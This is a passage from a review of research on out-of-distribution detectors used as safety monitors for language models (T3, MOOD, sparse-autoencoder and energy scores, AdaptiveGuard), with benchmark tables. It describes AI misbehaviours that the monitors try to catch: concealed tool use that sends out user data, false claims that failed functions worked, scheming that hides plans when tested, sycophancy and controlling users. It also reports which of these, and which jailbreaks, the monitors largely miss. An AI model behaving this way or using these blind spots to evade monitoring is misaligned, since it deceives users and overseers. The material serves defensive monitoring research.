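| Davidson (hate speech) | 4% | 22% | 62% | 11% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17% | 54% | 67% | 14% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 17% | 67% | 93% | 96% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 45% | 72% | 99% | 98% |
| BeaverTails (requests for harmful content) | 88% | 73% | 81% | 84% |

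T3 is clearly better on most of these. The paper's headline figure, a 37-fold reduction on OffensEval, is relative to DuoGuard, but the reduction relative to Perspective API is about 26-fold. On BeaverTails, T3 is worse than all three.

The low rates may partly reflect differences in style, since the safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant, whereas OffensEval consists of social media posts. T3 could separate the two without detecting offensive content, and the test included no harmless posts to check this. The same doubt applies to its false alarm rates of about 1% or less on harmful prompts about computer code and human resources.

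OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of these harmless prompts and tested it on others. The SVM version wrongly flagged 25% of them and the Gaussian version 22%. DuoGuard flagged 44%, PolyGuard 53% and a version of LlamaGuard 15%.

Another problem is that recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test. Among a thousand similar insults, each insult has close neighbours, so its ball is small and rarely contains a safe prompt. If the same insult arrived among ordinary requests, its ball would be larger. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, which do not depend on the other prompts, the false alarm rate on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The higher range is probably a better guide to a service where harmful prompts are rare.

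T3 was fitted to 30,000 safe English prompts and tested on harmful prompts in 14 languages. The AUROC of the SVM version stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.83 for Russian to 0.99 for French. But every comparison used the same safe prompts, so T3 may have flagged the Polish prompts, for example, because they were in Polish. The result does not show that T3 would accept harmless Polish prompts.

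### Failures that a guard model has not seen

Developers usually train a guard model on every failure they know about, which makes it hard to test the model on unfamiliar ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets that each cover a kind of misbehaviour left out of the training data. A language model checked samples of the training conversations for overlap with the test sets. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of them, and most of those flags were errors.

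Feng and colleagues then added two OOD detectors. One fits a single Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe conversations and measures the Mahalanobis distance from it. The other measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the OOD score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar failures, so they needed no examples of unfamiliar ones.

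The table shows the share of bad conversations caught when the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The guard model is based on Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | Misbehaves as in the training data | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 46% | 65% | 70% |
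| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or non-existent function worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Conceals actions such as sending out user data | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Notices a test and changes its behaviour to hide its plans | 37% | 48% | 51% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 50% | 54% | 60% |
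| Controlling | Tries to control what the user does | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | | 31% | 38% | 39% |

The guard model missed 9% of familiar failures and 69% of unfamiliar ones. Adding the OOD detectors increased detection of unfamiliar failures by about eight percentage points. (The paper's summary gives a rise from 39% to 45%, which includes the familiar failures.) At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.5%, the gain shrank to about two points.

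Neither detector helped much with deceptive function calls or insecure code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a single false claim after a failed function call hardly changes it. Perplexity helped more with sycophancy because a flattering reply is full of unusual words.

Adding OOD detection can take less compute than using a larger guard model. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 30% of unfamiliar failures when combined with both detectors, while one with 32 billion caught 28% on its own. For the largest Gemma model, however, adding both detectors raised the rate by less than half a percentage point, while adding only the Mahalanobis distance raised it by three.

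Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would make OOD detection unnecessary, and found that it helped with some unfamiliar failures, but not reliably. They trained one guard model on six of the seven test sets and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they counted the failures caught by at least one of six guard models, each trained on a single extra set. With the smallest Gemma model, training on all six sets together raised detection of scheming from 36% to 70%, but detection of jailbreaks went from 46% to 44%.

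### Scoring sparse features

A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes distances hard to estimate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to reduce this problem. This network rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In some of the models tested, about 100 of 16,384 features are active for a typical input, and similar inputs mostly activate the same ones. The paper calls this local sparsity.

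The simpler of its two detectors works in four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of the model's response, and convert them into sparse features.
2. Sort the safe examples into clusters.
3. Keep only the features that are most often active in the safe examples.
4. Score a new input by adding up the differences between its kept features and those of the nearest cluster centre.

The second detector learns which features to keep in each cluster and scores an input by its reconstruction error. The tests used about 206,000 safe examples per model and three kinds of unsafe text: harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table shows results averaged over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters.

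| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, fixed selection | 0.90 | 47% |
| Sparse features, learned selection | 0.91 | 62% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% |
| One-class SVM | 0.86 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.49 | 6% |
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |

One-class detection clearly works on these activations, but the evidence that local sparsity helps is weaker. A mixture of Gaussians on the raw activations did about as well as the better sparse detector. Choosing the most active features separately in each cluster, the most direct use of local sparsity, lowered the simpler detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.79. Selecting features helped two of the larger models, by 0.12 and 0.09, and made almost no difference to the other three. The trained classifier's large lead depends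 on having examples of the right kinds of unsafe text.

The false alarm rates in the table come from the test data. For actual use, the paper proposes setting a percentile threshold on separate safe examples. With 10,000 examples and a 5% target, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound puts the false alarm rate at no more than 6.4% with 95% confidence. The experiments did not use this procedure.

### Standard deviations or a one-class SVM

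Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a sparse autoencoder to compute what they call an energy score:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/m + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and m is the median reconstruction error in training. The strength of feature i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active in 1% of training examples has a weight of 4.6, while one active in half of them has a weight of zero. The score is therefore high when the autoencoder reconstructs an input badly or uses rare features to represent it.

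Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on children's stories without typos, then tested it on stories with typos in 80% of the words. They set the threshold at the mean score on normal data plus k standard deviations. The third column shows the values expected under a Gaussian distribution.

| k | False alarm rate | Gaussian prediction | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
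| 1 | 14.8% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 11.4% |

These normal scores were close to Gaussian, unlike the aircraft engine and ship scores described earlier, so k gave roughly the expected false alarm rate. The detection task was also easy, with an AUROC of 0.999. The AUROC fell to 0.82 when only 20% of the words had typos.

A one-class SVM was also tested on a harder problem, telling jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3.1 8B from those that failed. Using only the number of extra active features, it correctly classified 67% of the successful jailbreaks and 68% of the failed ones. The two tests used different models, inputs and tasks, so this result doesn't show that the SVM is a worse way to set a threshold.

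### Updating the guard after a flag

AdaptiveGuard is a small guard model, based on GPT-2, that is retrained in response to prompts flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD). Its OOD detector measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of two means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, so "normal" means familiar, whether safe or not. The system is not purely one-class, because its training also used 17,176 example jailbreaks to push familiar and unfamiliar prompts apart.

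Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of training scores. In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts instead of the intended 1%. Thresholds based on training scores often produce more false alarms than intended.

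After each flag, the system trains the guard model on the flagged prompt, changing only a small set of added weights. For each kind of attack, Yang and colleagues measured how many updates the guard needed to reach its best detection rate on 50 other prompts. The median was two, compared with four for LlamaGuard trained the same way. The attack that required the most updates took 38. The guard's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its starting value.

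However, every update in these tests used a jailbreak that the detector had correctly flagged. In normal use, where jailbreaks are rare, most flags would be false alarms, and automatic updates would mostly train the guard to block harmless requests. A person therefore needs to label the flagged prompts before the guard is trained on them.

### Unusual requests, ordinary wording and changing use

An obvious objection to these detectors is that they flag people for being unusual. Feng and colleagues tested this with 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 11%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98%.

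The proposed fix is to add harmless examples to the normal data after someone has checked them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. This is easy to do, but 7.6% is still far above the 1% target, and Swahili speakers would have had poor service until someone noticed the problem.

The local sparsity paper found the same weakness with two unfamiliar but harmless datasets. The simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. Harmless and harmful unfamiliar inputs mostly fell into different clusters, so rescaling the scores separately in each cluster brought the AUROC back to at least 0.96. The rescaling required labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, which a designer with only normal examples does not have. The paper also warns that operators annoyed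 by false alarms may raise the threshold and end up less safe than with an ordinary classifier. It advises against using such detectors alone.

The opposite problem arises when a harmful request uses ordinary wording. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. The two answers in a pair may differ by a single word, and some of the preferred ones contain profanity. Every method they tried, including T3, did about as well as guessing.

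Ganguly and colleagues argue that disguised requests can still leave traces. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. Polite wording therefore does not always get past the detector, but the BeaverTails result shows that plain harmful requests often do. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen for unusual text and a slower method that reasons about intent for borderline cases. MOOD's results support combining methods, although its combined monitor still missed most of the unfamiliar failures.

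Normal use also changes as people find new things to do with a model. AdaptiveGuard updates in response to new attacks, but it was tested on the same 954 ordinary prompts throughout, so its stable F1 does not measure how well it handles new harmless uses. As with other kinds of drift, a person has to review the flagged prompts before recalibrating. The harmless ones can then be added to the OOD detector's normal data and the harmful ones to the guard model's training data.

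### Scores without severity grades

None of these studies grades the severity of what it flags. T3's scores run from 0 to 1, but they are not probabilities of harm. Suresh and colleagues come closest, because their energy score rises with the amount of change in the text. It averaged 528 for ordinary children's stories, 569 when half the words had typos, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. By this measure, Shakespeare is a more serious departure than a story with typos in half its words.

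The number of active features also had some connection with model error. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions had typos, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 51%. With more typos, accuracy kept falling and the number of active features kept rising. These results are averages for each level of typos, so they do not show whether the score can identify which individual questions the model will get wrong.

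Wrong exam answers are also a poor measure of the harm a jailbreak could do. A detector may give a Base64 request for a pancake recipe the same score as one for bomb-making instructions. To grade the two differently, a system has to decode the text and assess what it asks for.
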